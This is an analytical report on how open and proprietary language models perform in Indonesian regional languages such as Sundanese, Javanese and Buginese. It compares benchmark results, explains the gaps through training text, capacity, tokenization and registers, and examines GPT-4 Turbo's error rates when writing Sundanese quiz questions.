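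The two rounds of regional training together closed about half of the gap between Gemma 2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in Sundanese causal reasoning, cultural questions and translation, and about a third in language inference. In Javanese, the share ranged from 36% in translation to 73% on cultural questions. These figures somewhat overstate the progress because Gemini was scored with fewer methods. Gemma 2 and Sahabat-AI had the same scoring options, so the extra method does not explain the improvement between them.

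Sahabat-AI also improved on Gemma 2 in Madurese, a language its model card doesn't list. It scored 69.9% on causal reasoning in casual Madurese, compared with Gemma 2's 58.9%. The training text may have contained some Madurese, or what the model learned from related languages may have carried over.

Here too, a newer general model came close to matching the regional one. Gemma 3 12B, which has no regional training but a third more parameters, scored within two points of Sahabat-AI on four of the six Sundanese tasks. Sahabat-AI led by more than five points on cultural questions and scored more than twice as high on factual questions without a passage. Both tasks depend on knowledge of Indonesia, so regional training may stay useful longest for them.

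### Mathematics in Javanese, Sundanese and Buginese

DeepSEA's mathematics problems are at school level. *MATH-IDN* (Xiao, Ni'mah and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 harder problems from MATH, a well-known English test. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 translated them into Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Buginese, and native speakers corrected the translations. The paper tests only open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so its scores don't measure the gap with proprietary models, but they do show how much small models' scores drop in each language.

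| Model | English | Indonesian | Javanese | Sundanese | Buginese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.8 | 48.4 | 42.8 | 37.6 | 39.0 |
| SEA-LION-v3.5-8B | 61.2 | 57.8 | 54.8 | 48.6 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.8 | 62.4 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.4 | 58.2 | 54.6 | 56.8 | 47.6 |

Three of these models were nearly tied in English but up to 19 points apart in Sundanese. Qwen did much better here than its 36.2% in DeepSEA would suggest, even though the problems are harder. The languages are different, since DeepSEA's average includes Khmer, Lao and Burmese. MATH problems also consist largely of formulas, which look the same in every language, whereas school problems are little stories.

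This version of SEA-LION is based on Llama and outscores Llama-3.1-8B by 12 points in Javanese, 11 in Sundanese and only 3 in Buginese. It is also a reasoning model, trained to work through problems at length, so training on regional text may not explain the whole improvement. But the two models' English scores are nearly identical, which suggests that the extra training mainly improved its handling of these languages. Bakpia, a 1.5-billion-parameter model made for Javanese, did poorly, solving 27.4% of the problems in Javanese and 39.8% in English.

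Xiao and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 translate the local-language problems into English before giving them to the open models. SEA-LION's score rose from 48.6% to 63.0% on the Sundanese problems and from 42.0% to 58.2% on the Buginese ones. It had scored 61.2% on the English originals, so translation by the proprietary model removed nearly all of the loss. Gemma gained at most about five points, because it had lost less to begin with.

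This is indirect evidence of a gap in understanding, since GPT-4.1 evidently extracted information from the Buginese text that SEA-LION missed. But it may exaggerate GPT-4.1's ability, because the Buginese versions began as GPT-4.1's own translations. Those are probably easier for it to translate back into English than text a Buginese speaker wrote from scratch.

### Cultural questions that take two steps

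Open models trail by less on questions about regional customs. In *No Shortcuts to Culture*, Permadi, Tan and colleagues (2026) made the IndoCulture questions harder by replacing the name of the province with a clue. One question is about the traditional cloth that a Mrs Gabe buys for her daughter-in-law in the region where people dance the Tor-tor at important ceremonies. A model has to work out that the region is North Sumatra and then choose *ulos* over two other fabrics. The new test, ID-MoCQA, has 7,795 questions, each in Indonesian and English.

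Guessing would score 33%. These are the results in Indonesian:

| Model | Type | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | proprietary | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | proprietary | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | open | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | open | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | open | 69.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | open | 67.5% |
| Merak-7B | open, Indonesian | 51.1% |
| SeaLLM-7B | open, regional | 51.0% |

Permadi and colleagues group DeepSeek-V3 with the two proprietary models. Anyone can download it, but few organisations can run a model with 671 billion parameters on their own machines. It scored within about five points of Claude and GPT-5, while open models with around 70 billion parameters were 10 to 12 points behind GPT-5-class systems. The two small regional models were about 30 points behind. All the larger models scored slightly higher in Indonesian than in English, so the use of Indonesian did not lower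 their scores.

Three Indonesian graduates averaged 70%, less than the best four models. Residents of each province wrote the original questions, but the graduates had to answer about all eleven provinces, so the result does not mean that these models know a culture better than the people who live in it. The graduates scored 84% on Bali, West Java and Central Java, close to the leading models' 86%, but 65% on provinces far from the country's political and economic centres, such as Papua and Aceh, where the models scored 77%.

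The leading models' mistakes often came from choosing the best-documented custom. Asked about casual dining in Aceh, Claude, GPT-5 and DeepSeek all chose an elaborate ceremonial curry over the everyday grilled meat. Acehnese families hold one pregnancy ceremony in the third month, but all three models chose the eighth, perhaps because seventh-month ceremonies are better known elsewhere in Indonesia.

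Claude's first place deserves some suspicion because the same Claude model wrote the clues and, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, helped filter the questions. When Permadi and colleagues checked this filtering against human judgments, annotators found about 22% of the accepted questions unacceptable. Later checks fixed some of the faults. Any advantage for Claude was probably small, because the leading models identified the right province more than 96% of the time and made most of their errors in the second step, which used answer options that residents had written for IndoCulture.

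### Newer open models

The open models discussed so far in this section date from 2025 or earlier. Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues (2026), in *Pancasila-Dilemmas*, tested several later ones, but only in Indonesian and on value judgments. They had GPT-4o write 1,834 dilemmas from news stories, such as whether to enforce a rule or show compassion, each with four possible decisions. Five Indonesians answered every question. A model's score is the average share of the five who chose the same option as the model, so no answer is marked right or wrong.

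The best open models did as well as the proprietary ones. With one of two prompts, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.5-27B both scored 0.508, GPT-5.4 scored 0.503 and GPT-4o scored 0.500. Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5, a much larger open model, also scored 0.503. With the other prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 0.515 and Gemma 0.513. The Indonesians disagreed with each other so often that the highest possible score was only about 0.62, judging by the normalised results that Supryadi and colleagues report.

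This tie is weak evidence that the gap has closed, because the test hardly separates good models from mediocre ones. Gemma-2-9B, a small model from 2024, scored 0.479, only about three points out of 100 behind the leaders, but it was 35 points behind Gemini in DeepSEA's low-resource mathematics. Models also answered with a single letter, so the test doesn't measure how well they write Indonesian or Javanese.

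Indonesia's own models have also grown. In June 2025, Indosat, a telecom operator, and GoTo launched a 70-billion-parameter version of Sahabat-AI (Fortune, 2025). GoTo lists Javanese, Sundanese, Balinese and Batak as the regional languages its models cover, and says the models are based on SEA-LION, further pretrained on Indonesian text and then tuned. In October 2026, GoTo released a 27-billion-parameter model for Indonesian and four regional languages, according to a paid article in The Jakarta Post, *GoTo unveils open-source local language AI model at Bali Tech Week* (2026).

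Neither DeepSEA nor ID-MoCQA includes any version of Sahabat-AI, and LoraxBench includes only the 9-billion-parameter version. The most informative comparison for the new model would be with the general model it was built on. A high score alone would not show that GoTo's training had helped, as SEA-LION v4 demonstrates.

### Have open models passed the original GPT-4?

Open models passed GPT-4 long ago on at least one shared test, sentiment labelling, where Komodo and Aya-101 both beat a 2023 version of GPT-4. That task is too simple to be much evidence of general ability.

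On harder tests, open models and GPT-4 can be compared only indirectly. GPT-4 scored 69.8% on the full IndoMMLU exam, which was mostly in Indonesian. On DeepSEA's science questions, which come from IndoMMLU, the open model Gemma-3-27B averaged 76.2% in the four high-resource languages and 71.5% in the eight low-resource ones. Gemma therefore answered Indonesian science questions in languages such as Javanese, Sundanese and Khmer about as accurately as GPT-4 answered the full exam.

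The two results are not directly comparable. The full exam also covers history, religion and local languages, which may be easier or harder than physics. Han and colleagues prompted their models to reason step by step, which usually raises scores in science. The Indonesian originals have also been online since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on them, and answers memorised in Indonesian might carry over to the Sundanese versions.

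The later tests used newer proprietary models instead of GPT-4. In *Pancasila-Dilemmas*, Gemma-4-31B scored higher than GPT-4o with both prompts, but by less than one point out of a hundred. DeepSEA's oldest proprietary models are from the Gemini 2.5 generation, which is two years newer than GPT-4. The best open models probably now surpass the original GPT-4 in most of these languages, given how much Gemma improved in a single generation. No one has published a comparison that would settle whether they also write better in Sundanese or Javanese, the ability that matters most to someone who wants an assistant in those languages.

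## Why do open models lose more as a language gets rarer?

The best-supported explanation for why open models lose more in rarer languages is a shortage of training text, which leaves them with too little vocabulary and too few local facts. Small models also have less capacity for many languages. Tokenization, the way a model splits text into units, is a serious problem in Lao and Burmese but explains little of the loss in Javanese or Sundanese.

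### The supply of text

*Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?* (2024) reports that CC100, a collection of web text in 100 languages, contains 55.6 billion tokens of English and 10 million of Sundanese, its smallest language. The ratio is 5,560 to one, even though the English came from one snapshot of the web and the other languages from eleven. Later projects found more text. *Goldfish* (2024), which introduced small single-language models for 350 languages, lists 142 million tokens of Sundanese and 115 million of Javanese. Each amount is less than a thousandth of the 200 billion tokens that AI Singapore used to continue pretraining SEA-LION v3.

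Much of the text in rare languages also covers a narrow range of subjects. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a web collection with 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70% of them, more than half of the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly Bible sites. A model trained on this text will learn religious vocabulary better than everyday vocabulary. Wikipedia can be poor material too. Its Buginese articles are short and use few distinct words, which *NusaWrites* (2023) takes as a sign of boilerplate. Language labels are also unreliable. FineWeb2 lists 3.4 GB of Middle High German, which died out around 1500, but less than 2.4 GB each of Javanese and Sundanese.

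An older experiment suggests that more real text helps. *IndoNLG* (2021) collected all the pages labelled Javanese or Sundanese that Common Crawl published between August 2018 and April 2021. This raised the Sundanese share of its mostly Indonesian training text from about 0.5% to 2.1%, and the retrained model improved significantly. The results also suggested that the amount of text matters more for writing a low-resource language than for reading it, which would help explain why open models do so badly at translating into these languages.

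Developers also choose how much of the available text to use. *Apertus* (2025) trained its open model on all 1,811 languages of its main web collection in their natural proportions, so languages that are rare on the web stayed rare in training. For version 3 of its models, AI Singapore kept web pages in only ten languages, including Indonesian, Khmer and Lao, and discarded those in Javanese and Sundanese (*SEA-LION*, 2025). *OpenSeal* (2026) lists the training languages for the Gemma-based version 4, and Javanese, Sundanese, Cebuano and Ilocano are not among them.

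Those four are half of the low-resource languages in the DeepSEA benchmark, so their absence from training helps explain why SEA-LION v4 barely improved on Gemma 3 there, but only partly, because the training included the other four (Malay, Burmese, Khmer and Lao). Version 4.8 includes Javanese and Sundanese, but with sampling weights of 0.25 each, compared with 10 for Indonesian instruction data alone (*SEA-LION-v4.8*, 2026).

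The regional model Sailor2 is a better test of what more text can do, because its training covered all eight languages. Its developers enlarged Qwen2.5 and trained it further. In Aji and Cohn's tests of casual Sundanese, the 8-billion-parameter version beat Qwen2.5-7B by 14 points in causal reasoning and 10 in language inference. However, it scored 45 in reading comprehension to Qwen's 70, so the further training apparently also damaged some abilities.

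### Competition for a model's capacity

All the languages in a model share the same parameters. Adding languages can make the model worse at the ones it already covered, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality. This effect is hard to measure because adding languages usually also leaves less text or training time for each one.

*Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the text and computation per language fixed. Pixel models take images of text as input, so tokenization doesn't affect the results. Adding languages to a four-language model lowered its performance in the original four on all five benchmarks, and new languages in a familiar script lowered it about as much as those in new scripts. A larger model with the added languages beat the small four-language model on every benchmark.

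Estimates vary on how much a model's performance in each language drops as more languages are added. *ATLAS* (2025) calls the effect mild and calculates that supporting four times as many languages equally well requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much training text in total. Each language would then need only about 69% as much text as before, because text in one language also partly helps the model learn others.

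*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) found a steeper decline in a narrower task, converting informal spelling to standard spelling. Performance peaked at two or three languages on average. By twelve languages, it had fallen by about 40% even when each added language brought more training text, and by 52% when the total amount of text stayed fixed.

In theory, a model should need little extra room to represent more languages. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 10 languages to 100 would roughly double the space needed, and going to 1,000 would triple it. But the proof shows only that a good arrangement exists. Training may not find it, and the same paper measures a decline in trained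 models. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), which tested 25 to 400 languages in a 3-billion-parameter model, uses the term "curse of capacity" instead of "curse of multilinguality", because a model can absorb only a limited amount of text in any language.

The two sizes of Gemma 3 that Han and colleagues tested in DeepSEA give a direct idea of what extra capacity does:

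| Task | English, 12B | English, 27B | Low-resource, 12B | Low-resource, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (% correct) | 92.8 | 96.0 | 77.2 | 83.6 |
| Science (% correct) | 71.0 | 79.2 | 63.6 | 71.5 |
| Reading (word overlap) | 84.7 | 85.5 | 71.5 | 73.9 |
| Summaries (character overlap) | 33.4 | 33.1 | 27.5 | 29.7 |
| Translation (errors, lower is better) | – | – | 8.6 | 6.1 |

In mathematics, the larger model's advantage was twice as big in the low-resource languages as in English, although English scores had little room to rise. Its summaries were better only in the low-resource languages. In science, it scored about eight points higher than the smaller model in both English and the low-resource languages, which looks more like extra knowledge of science than a better grasp of Javanese or Khmer.

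Training seems to matter more than size at this scale. Gemma 3 12B has less than half as many parameters as the previous generation's Gemma 2 27B, but beat it by about six points in both mathematics and science in low-resource languages. Google doesn't publish Gemini's size or training text, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributes to its lead.

Averages such as DeepSEA's can also hide losses in individual languages. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a study of models that use only some of their parameters for each token, warns that some languages can get worse even if average quality holds steady as languages are added.

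### Tokenization

A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, usually built from character sequences that are common in a large text sample. If that sample is mostly English, the tokenizer keeps common English words whole and splits words from rarer languages into several tokens.

A sentence in Aji and Cohn's benchmark means "After a battle against the Romans, Muawiyah and his soldiers were victorious." In casual Sundanese it is *Sanggeus perang ngalawan Romawi, Muawiyah jeung pasukan meunang*. Suppose a tokenizer has one token for each English word except the name, which it splits into four. The English sentence then takes 15 tokens, ignoring punctuation. If it splits the Sundanese into *Sang-ge-us per-ang ng-al-awan Rom-awi*, the same four tokens for the name, and *je-ung pas-ukan me-un-ang*, the Sundanese sentence takes 21. The tokenizer's fertility for Sundanese relative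 to English is therefore 21 divided by 15, or 1.4, on this sentence.

At a fertility of 7, or seven tokens per word, the 15-word sentence would take 105 tokens. A training run of a given length would cover only a seventh as much of the language as it would at one token per word, and the model would have to assemble each word from fragments that mean little by themselves.

Han and colleagues compared the fertility (the average number of tokens per word) of the Gemini-3-Pro, Gemma-3 and GPT-5 tokenizers. All three were close to 1 for languages in the Latin alphabet, such as Indonesian and Malay. The difference was largest in Lao, where GPT-5's fertility was nearly 7 and Gemini's was 2.3. Gemma's tokenizer also handled the non-Latin scripts much better than GPT-5's.

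Tokenization therefore explains little of the gap in Javanese and Sundanese, which are written in the Latin alphabet in these tests. It does not explain the overall ranking either. GPT-5.6-Luna comfortably beat Gemma 3 27B in low-resource mathematics and tied with Gemini for the best translations, even though its tokenization is the least efficient of the three families, assuming its tokenizer resembles GPT-5's.

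Older tokenizers were less suited to Indonesian languages than to English. In *Tokenizations for Austronesian Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) ran GPT-2's tokenizer on 1,000 sentences in English, Indonesian and ten regional languages, including Javanese, Sundanese and Buginese. The tokenizer used the fewest tokens per character in English. They propose splitting words into syllables instead, following the logic of Indonesia's traditional scripts. With 2,843 tokens taken from an Indonesian dictionary, their method used about 0.4 tokens per character in all the regional languages, roughly as many as GPT-2's tokenizer, but related languages shared more of the tokens. They did not train a model with this method, so it is unknown whether it would improve a model's Javanese.

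Poor tokenization can hold models back in non-Latin scripts. AI Singapore built SEA-LION v4.8 on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and kept its tokenizer, which produces about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer. On a regional test suite, further training raised the 30-billion-parameter model's Burmese score from 3.2 to 10.6 and the 120-billion-parameter model's from 5.0 to 31.4. The larger model improved far more even though its continued pretraining used less than a quarter as much text, so capacity can partly make up for a bad tokenizer, though its longer final stage of training may also have helped. Its Burmese score was still far below its 73.1 in Indonesian.

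More training text cannot fix a tokenizer, because the tokenizer splits the new text with the same vocabulary. Developers can add tokens, as Owen and colleagues did for Komodo, but the model then has to learn what the new tokens mean.

Scripts also cause errors that have little to do with understanding. When Han and colleagues asked models to copy answers from passages in scripts with their own numerals, the models often wrote Western digits instead. Partly as a result, every model they compared except Gemini-3-Pro copied answers exactly much less often in Burmese and Khmer.

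### Dependence on English

Models often do better in a rare language if they do part of the work in English. Han and colleagues compared two prompts for the mathematics and science questions, which were in Southeast Asian languages. One prompt gave its instructions in English and told the model to reason step by step in English. The other gave its instructions in the language of the question and told the model to reason in that language.

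In both mathematics and science, the models were at least as accurate when they reasoned in English as when they reasoned in the local language. Reasoning in English helped more in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, and more in science than in mathematics. Gemma-3-12B and SEA-LION v4 improved noticeably on the science questions, while Gemini-2.5-Pro did almost equally well in mathematics with either prompt. The open models answered more of the same questions when they reasoned in English, so they had evidently understood some questions that they failed to work through in the local language. But the two prompts also gave their instructions in different languages, so the models may have failed some questions because they misunderstood the instructions.

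The benefit is clearer in the summaries. Normally, the model read an English article and summarized it in one sentence, written directly in the target language. When SEA-LION v4 instead wrote the sentence in English and then translated it, its score on chrF, which measures character overlap, rose by 4.4 points in low-resource languages and 1.0 in high-resource ones. If it started from the 28.8 it scored in the main tests, the change closed about three fifths of its gap to Gemini 3.7 without any training. SEA-LION could evidently find an article's main point and translate a sentence, but had trouble doing both at once.

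Training on more Sundanese web pages should make a model write the language more fluently, but those pages seldom contain worked physics solutions. A teacher model could write such solutions in large numbers.

### Interference from related languages

*Lawas* means "week" in Ilocano and "body" in Cebuano, another language of the Philippines. Han and colleagues found that some models, given an Ilocano mathematics problem about weeks, began reasoning about bodies or health. They say this was not a dominant cause of errors, but suspect the same could happen between Thai and Lao or between Indonesian and Malay.

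Sundanese also has words that can mislead a model that knows Indonesian. *Amis* means "sweet" in Sundanese but "fishy-smelling" in Indonesian. Aji and Cohn told models that the local languages resemble Indonesian and asked them to think of Indonesian equivalents for unfamiliar words. This lowered scores across languages and models, and they suspect such false friends were part of the reason.

Related languages probably still help more than they hurt. Banjar and Buginese have similar numbers of speakers (4.0 million and 4.3 million), but Banjar, a close relative of Indonesian, was among the easier languages in one set of tests, while Buginese, which is more distantly related, was among the hardest. SEA-LION v4.8 also improved in Filipino without any dedicated Filipino text in its continued pretraining. AI Singapore credits other languages and broader multilingual improvements, although the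 later instruction tuning did include Filipino.

More training text in the right language should reduce the confusion, since with enough Ilocano text, *lawas* will repeatedly appear near words for days and months. Synthetic text from a teacher model that confuses the two languages would reinforce the mistake.

### Registers

Most models handle Ngoko, casual Javanese, better than the formal Krama. Aji and Cohn attribute this to Ngoko being more common in everyday use and in online text. The Javanese Wikipedia, for example, is mostly in the casual register. These are their scores for Javanese:

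| Task | Gemma 3 12B, Ngoko | Gemma 3 12B, Krama | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Ngoko | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Krama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 80.3 | 79.2 | 91.8 | 90.4 |
| Language inference | 72.9 | 68.1 | 83.1 | 81.3 |
| Cultural questions | 66.5 | 61.0 | 77.3 | 78.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 69.1 | 72.0 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Questions without the passage | 9.5 | 8.8 | 16.5 | 15.5 |
| Translation into Indonesian | 79.6 | 77.3 | 85.5 | 86.0 |

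On average, Gemini scored 0.4 points lower in Krama than in Ngoko, and Gemma scored 1.9 points lower. Aji and Cohn describe the advantage for Ngoko as consistent across all models and tasks, but Gemini did slightly better in Krama on three of the six tasks.

General Javanese training does not necessarily close this gap. Sahabat-AI, an Indonesian model built on Gemma 2, scored higher than Gemma 2 in both registers, but its average score was still 2.6 points lower in Krama, compared with a 2.7-point drop for Gemma 2. Web text would probably have the same limitation, since most of it is casual. Closing the gap would require text chosen or written specifically to be in Krama.

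Sundanese and Madurese show no consistent pattern. Gemma 3 12B scored about nine points higher in formal Sundanese than in casual Sundanese on translation, but six points lower on cultural questions. Aji and Cohn suggest that people use formal Sundanese and Madurese more often than Krama, including online. Differences in how the translators worded the two versions may also have affected the scores.

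### Missing language, missing local knowledge and missing capacity

These causes leave a model short of language skill, knowledge or capacity, and a few comparisons can help show which one. If a model answers a question correctly only in English translation, it lacked skill in the original language. If it still fails in English, it may lack the knowledge. If a larger model with the same training succeeds, the smaller one probably lacked capacity.

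Synthetic data is most promising for filling gaps in a model's command of a language, such as limited vocabulary, weak writing, confusion with related languages and unfamiliar registers. A teacher model that knows Sundanese or Krama well can write as much of it as a student model can use. Gemini's scores in Krama are encouraging, but they measure reading, not the writing a teacher must do.

GPT-3.5 did poorly on questions about Minangkabau culture even though they were in Indonesian, a much more widely used language than Minangkabau. Synthetic text can supply this missing local knowledge only if its facts are right. The teacher model that writes the text can draw only on what it has learned or on documents it is given. Claude, GPT-5 and DeepSeek all got the timing of an Acehnese pregnancy ceremony wrong, and any of them could repeat the mistake in thousands of fluent stories.

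Lack of capacity is the hardest cause to fix with data, because more text doesn't make a model larger or change its tokenizer. Training on more languages can even make a small model worse at those it already handles. But a developer can devote a model's capacity to one language or one task, which is how the tiny IndoBART outperformed GPT-3.5 at summarising Buginese dialogues.

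## What happened when GPT-4 wrote questions in Sundanese?

About half of the Sundanese questions that GPT-4 Turbo wrote in late 2023 contained an error, compared with just under a third of its Indonesian ones. Adapting English questions instead left errors in 85% of the Sundanese results. These figures come from Putri and colleagues, who built a set of nearly 9,000 multiple-choice questions about common sense and everyday culture in the two languages. Native speakers wrote about a third of the questions from the same list of topics that GPT-4 Turbo used, so comparing the two groups shows fairly directly what the model could write in Sundanese and what it left out.

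### How the team built the questions

| Set | Writer | Indonesian | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted | GPT-4 Turbo, from English questions | 1,855 | 1,855 |
| Newly generated | GPT-4 Turbo, from a list of concepts | 1,063 | 1,183 |
| Human-written | Native speakers, from the same list | 1,498 | 1,499 |

The adapted questions came from CommonsenseQA, an English test of about 12,000 questions. To find the ones that made no sense in Indonesia, the team asked GPT-3.5 Turbo five differently worded questions about each concept, such as whether snow can be found in West Java, and took the majority answer. They also selected every question containing a person's name or a place, because all the names and places in a trial had been Western. GPT-4 Turbo then rewrote about 2,000 questions in Indonesian. In a question about James looking for koalas in the wrong environment, it changed James to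 Budi, the koalas to orangutans, and the answer option Siberia to the Sahara.

GPT-4 Turbo could not do the same directly in Sundanese. In a trial, 90% of its adaptations from English contained errors, half of them because the model had made something up. It adapted "bald eagle" into Indonesian as *elang Jawa*, the Javan hawk-eagle, but into Sundanese as *garuda puspa*, which literally means "eagle flower" and is not a real bird. The team therefore used Google's translation program to turn the Indonesian versions into Sundanese. As a check, they translated the results back into Indonesian and discarded any that differed too much from the original.

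GPT-4 Turbo wrote the newly generated questions without an English original. A person first listed 150 concepts for each of five categories (food, places, culture, history and activities). The food concepts were things like "duck" or "lime leaves", never the names of particular dishes. Each English prompt named a category and up to five concepts, and asked for one question per concept with five options and the correct answer. The team then discarded duplicates and any question that left out its concept. The list fixed the topics, which often become repetitive when a model chooses them, but GPT-4 Turbo still had to supply something Indonesian or Sundanese to ask about each one.

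Putri and colleagues first compared GPT-4 Turbo and Merak, an open Indonesian model, as possible question generators. GPT-4 Turbo's newly generated questions won about 90% of the comparisons. Many of Merak's questions had obvious answers ("Is corn edible?"), and one was about who led the first presidential election campaign in the United States.

The human-written questions came from 12 native speakers, six for each language, who had lived in the relevant region for at least 15 years. Five of the 12 had degrees in linguistics. Each speaker wrote 250 questions, so two people wrote questions for every concept, and then answered the 1,250 questions that the other five members of their team wrote. The set cost more than $3,000, or a little over a dollar per question.

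The native speakers' first drafts had faults too. One asked which cakes people usually serve at Eid, but all five options were correct. Another asked what people usually do at a railway station, and its author marked "accompany friends or relatives" as correct and "get on and off the train" as wrong. Reviewers sent such questions back for correction, whereas GPT-4 Turbo's questions went through only automatic filters. Putri and colleagues give no error rate for the human drafts, so their figures show how much editing the model's questions needed, but not how those questions compared with the human first drafts.

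### Errors in the questions

The team checked 158 adapted questions and 300 newly generated ones in each language. Any error, even a typo, disqualified a question. The table shows the percentage of questions with no error and with each type of error.

| | Adapted, Indonesian | Adapted, Sundanese | Generated, Indonesian | Generated, Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 75.3 | 15.2 | 68.7 | 51.0 |
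| Translation | 8.2 | 41.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong language | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Sentence structure | 3.2 | 10.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fluency | 7.0 | 23.4 | 11.3 | 18.0 |
| Context | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Subjective question | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Typos and mechanics | 3.8 | 7.6 | 17.0 | 16.3 |

In Indonesian, adaptation appears to have worked slightly better than generation, but with samples this small the difference could be chance. More than half of the errors in the generated questions were typos, which are easy to fix. Ignoring typos, 86% of the generated questions and 79% of the adapted ones were acceptable.

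In Sundanese, generated questions were clearly better than adapted ones. The poor result for adapted questions reflects the translation program more than GPT-4 Turbo, which had written only the Indonesian versions. The program translated *cicak*, the small gecko found on house walls, as *kadal imah* ("house lizard"), and translated only half of the phrase for "dental clinic". It got the central concept right in 77% of the questions, but most of the surrounding sentences still had errors.

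Translating the questions back into Indonesian evidently did not catch most of these mistakes. This check tests whether the meaning is preserved. A program can produce clumsy Sundanese and still recover the original Indonesian sentence from it, so the check is a poor test of whether the sentence sounds natural to a Sundanese speaker.

The questions GPT-4 Turbo wrote in Sundanese had different faults. Nearly a fifth were not fluent, and about one in 15 was in the wrong language, usually because it contained Indonesian words or phrases. Sundanese has its own prefixes and suffixes, and Putri and colleagues suggest that the model had seen too few of them in training. 67% of the questions were acceptable if typos are ignored.

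The prompt asked only for "Sundanese", without specifying formal or casual, and reviewers did not check register separately. They might have marked mixed registers as a fluency error or let them pass. Mixing registers matters little in a quiz, but an assistant trained on such text could easily sound rude to an older person.

### Errors in the answer options

The team checked the five answer options for each question separately. Here are the percentages of option sets with no error and with each type of error:

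| | Adapted, Indonesian | Adapted, Sundanese | Generated, Indonesian | Generated, Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 62.7 | 38.6 | 93.0 | 58.7 |
| Translation | 3.8 | 47.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong language | 0 | 0 | 0 | 31.7 |
| Invalid options | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 8.3 |
| Fluency or context | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Typos and mechanics | 31.0 | 11.4 | 0.7 | 0 |

GPT-4 Turbo usually generated sensible answer options for the Sundanese questions but often did not write them in Sundanese. Nearly a third of the sets of five options were in the wrong language, while only 8% were invalid, for example because none of the options was correct. If the wrong-language sets are counted as acceptable, the share without errors rises to 90%, almost as high as in Indonesian.

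GPT-4 wrote answer options in the wrong language far more often than questions. Having to include a concept from the list may have helped keep each question in Sundanese, whereas the prompt supplied no words for the options. If so, giving the model a few Sundanese answers as examples might have prevented many of the errors, but the team didn't test this.

Putri and colleagues do not report how many items had no errors in either the question or the options. The separate error rates for questions and options put that share between 10% and 51% for the Sundanese items GPT-4 Turbo generated. It would be about 30% if the two kinds of error were unrelated. At least 49% of the Sundanese items, and probably more, would therefore have needed editing to make the test flawless. For Indonesian, the share of error-free items was between 62% and 69%.

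Putri and colleagues changed their interpretation of these results between the two versions of their paper, although the share of error-free questions and options stayed the same. In the first version, from February 2024, they wrote that adapting and generating synthetic data "is not useful for low-resource languages". In the final version, they called direct generation more promising than adaptation or translation, and wrote that GPT-4 Turbo had adequate general knowledge in both languages.

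They also relabelled the wrong-language options, which the first version had classified as translation errors. That label was misleading because GPT-4 Turbo had written the options without translating anything. The new label makes the fault look easier to fix, since a language-identification program could flag many of the options written in Indonesian. It would be less reliable on very short ones because Indonesian and Sundanese share many words.

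The more favourable reading seems right if the alternative is translation, which produced usable Sundanese much less often. The earlier warning still applies to anyone who plans to use the output unchecked.

### General questions and a narrower vocabulary

Even GPT-4 Turbo's correct questions were often less Indonesian than those from native speakers. These pairs, translated from Indonesian, each start from the same concept:

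| Concept | GPT-4 Turbo's question and answer | Native speaker's question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest | What do people usually do when the harvest season arrives? Pick the crops. | What do villagers do after a successful harvest? Hold a *syukuran*, a gathering to give thanks. |
| Crackers | What is the usual main ingredient of crackers? Tapioca flour. | What are *rambak* crackers made of? Animal skin. |
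| Era | Which era is marked by the end of the Cold War and the Soviet collapse? The post-Cold War era. | How long did the New Order last in Indonesia? 32 years. |
| Mountain | Where are mountains usually located? In the highlands. | What is Indonesia's highest mountain? Jaya Wijaya. |

Someone who had never been to Indonesia could answer at least three of the model's questions. The native speakers' questions require knowledge of a local custom, a particular snack, the Suharto government or the country's geography. The instructions may have contributed to this difference. The model was prompted for "Indonesian commonsense" questions on a topic such as history, and a question about the Cold War written in Indonesian arguably qualifies. The native speakers were explicitly told to write about daily life or local culture.

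When GPT-4 Turbo did write about a local tradition, it tended to choose a famous one. Given the concept "dance", it asked which of five dances was a traditional dance from Bali and gave *kecak*, which is well known to tourists, as the answer. But another option, *pendet*, is also Balinese, so a model that chose it would be marked wrong for a correct answer. A native speaker's question on the same concept had *pendet* as the answer, but it had much the same flaw, because one of its wrong options was *topeng*, or masked dance, which Balinese dancers also perform. That question had passed human review.

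The adapted questions also rely on famous examples. GPT-4 Turbo found an acceptable Indonesian concept for 96% of the English ones in the sample, but three quarters were simple translations, such as *menara* for "tower". When it had to find a local substitute, it often chose the Komodo dragon. Putri and colleagues suggest that the model had too few alternatives to draw on, or that many English concepts had no direct Indonesian equivalent. Even if each question about a Komodo dragon is good, a student model trained on hundreds of them would learn little about Indonesia's other animals.

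The human-written set contained 8,596 unique tokens (roughly, distinct words), and the generated set contained 6,677. Only the native speakers used words such as *kalis*, which describes dough that has been kneaded until smooth, and *cimol*, a street snack made from tapioca.

The human-written set has about a third more questions, which probably accounts for much of the difference in distinct words, since a larger set normally contains more of them. It may not account for all of the difference, because vocabulary tends to grow more slowly than the amount of text. A fairer comparison would use equal numbers of questions.

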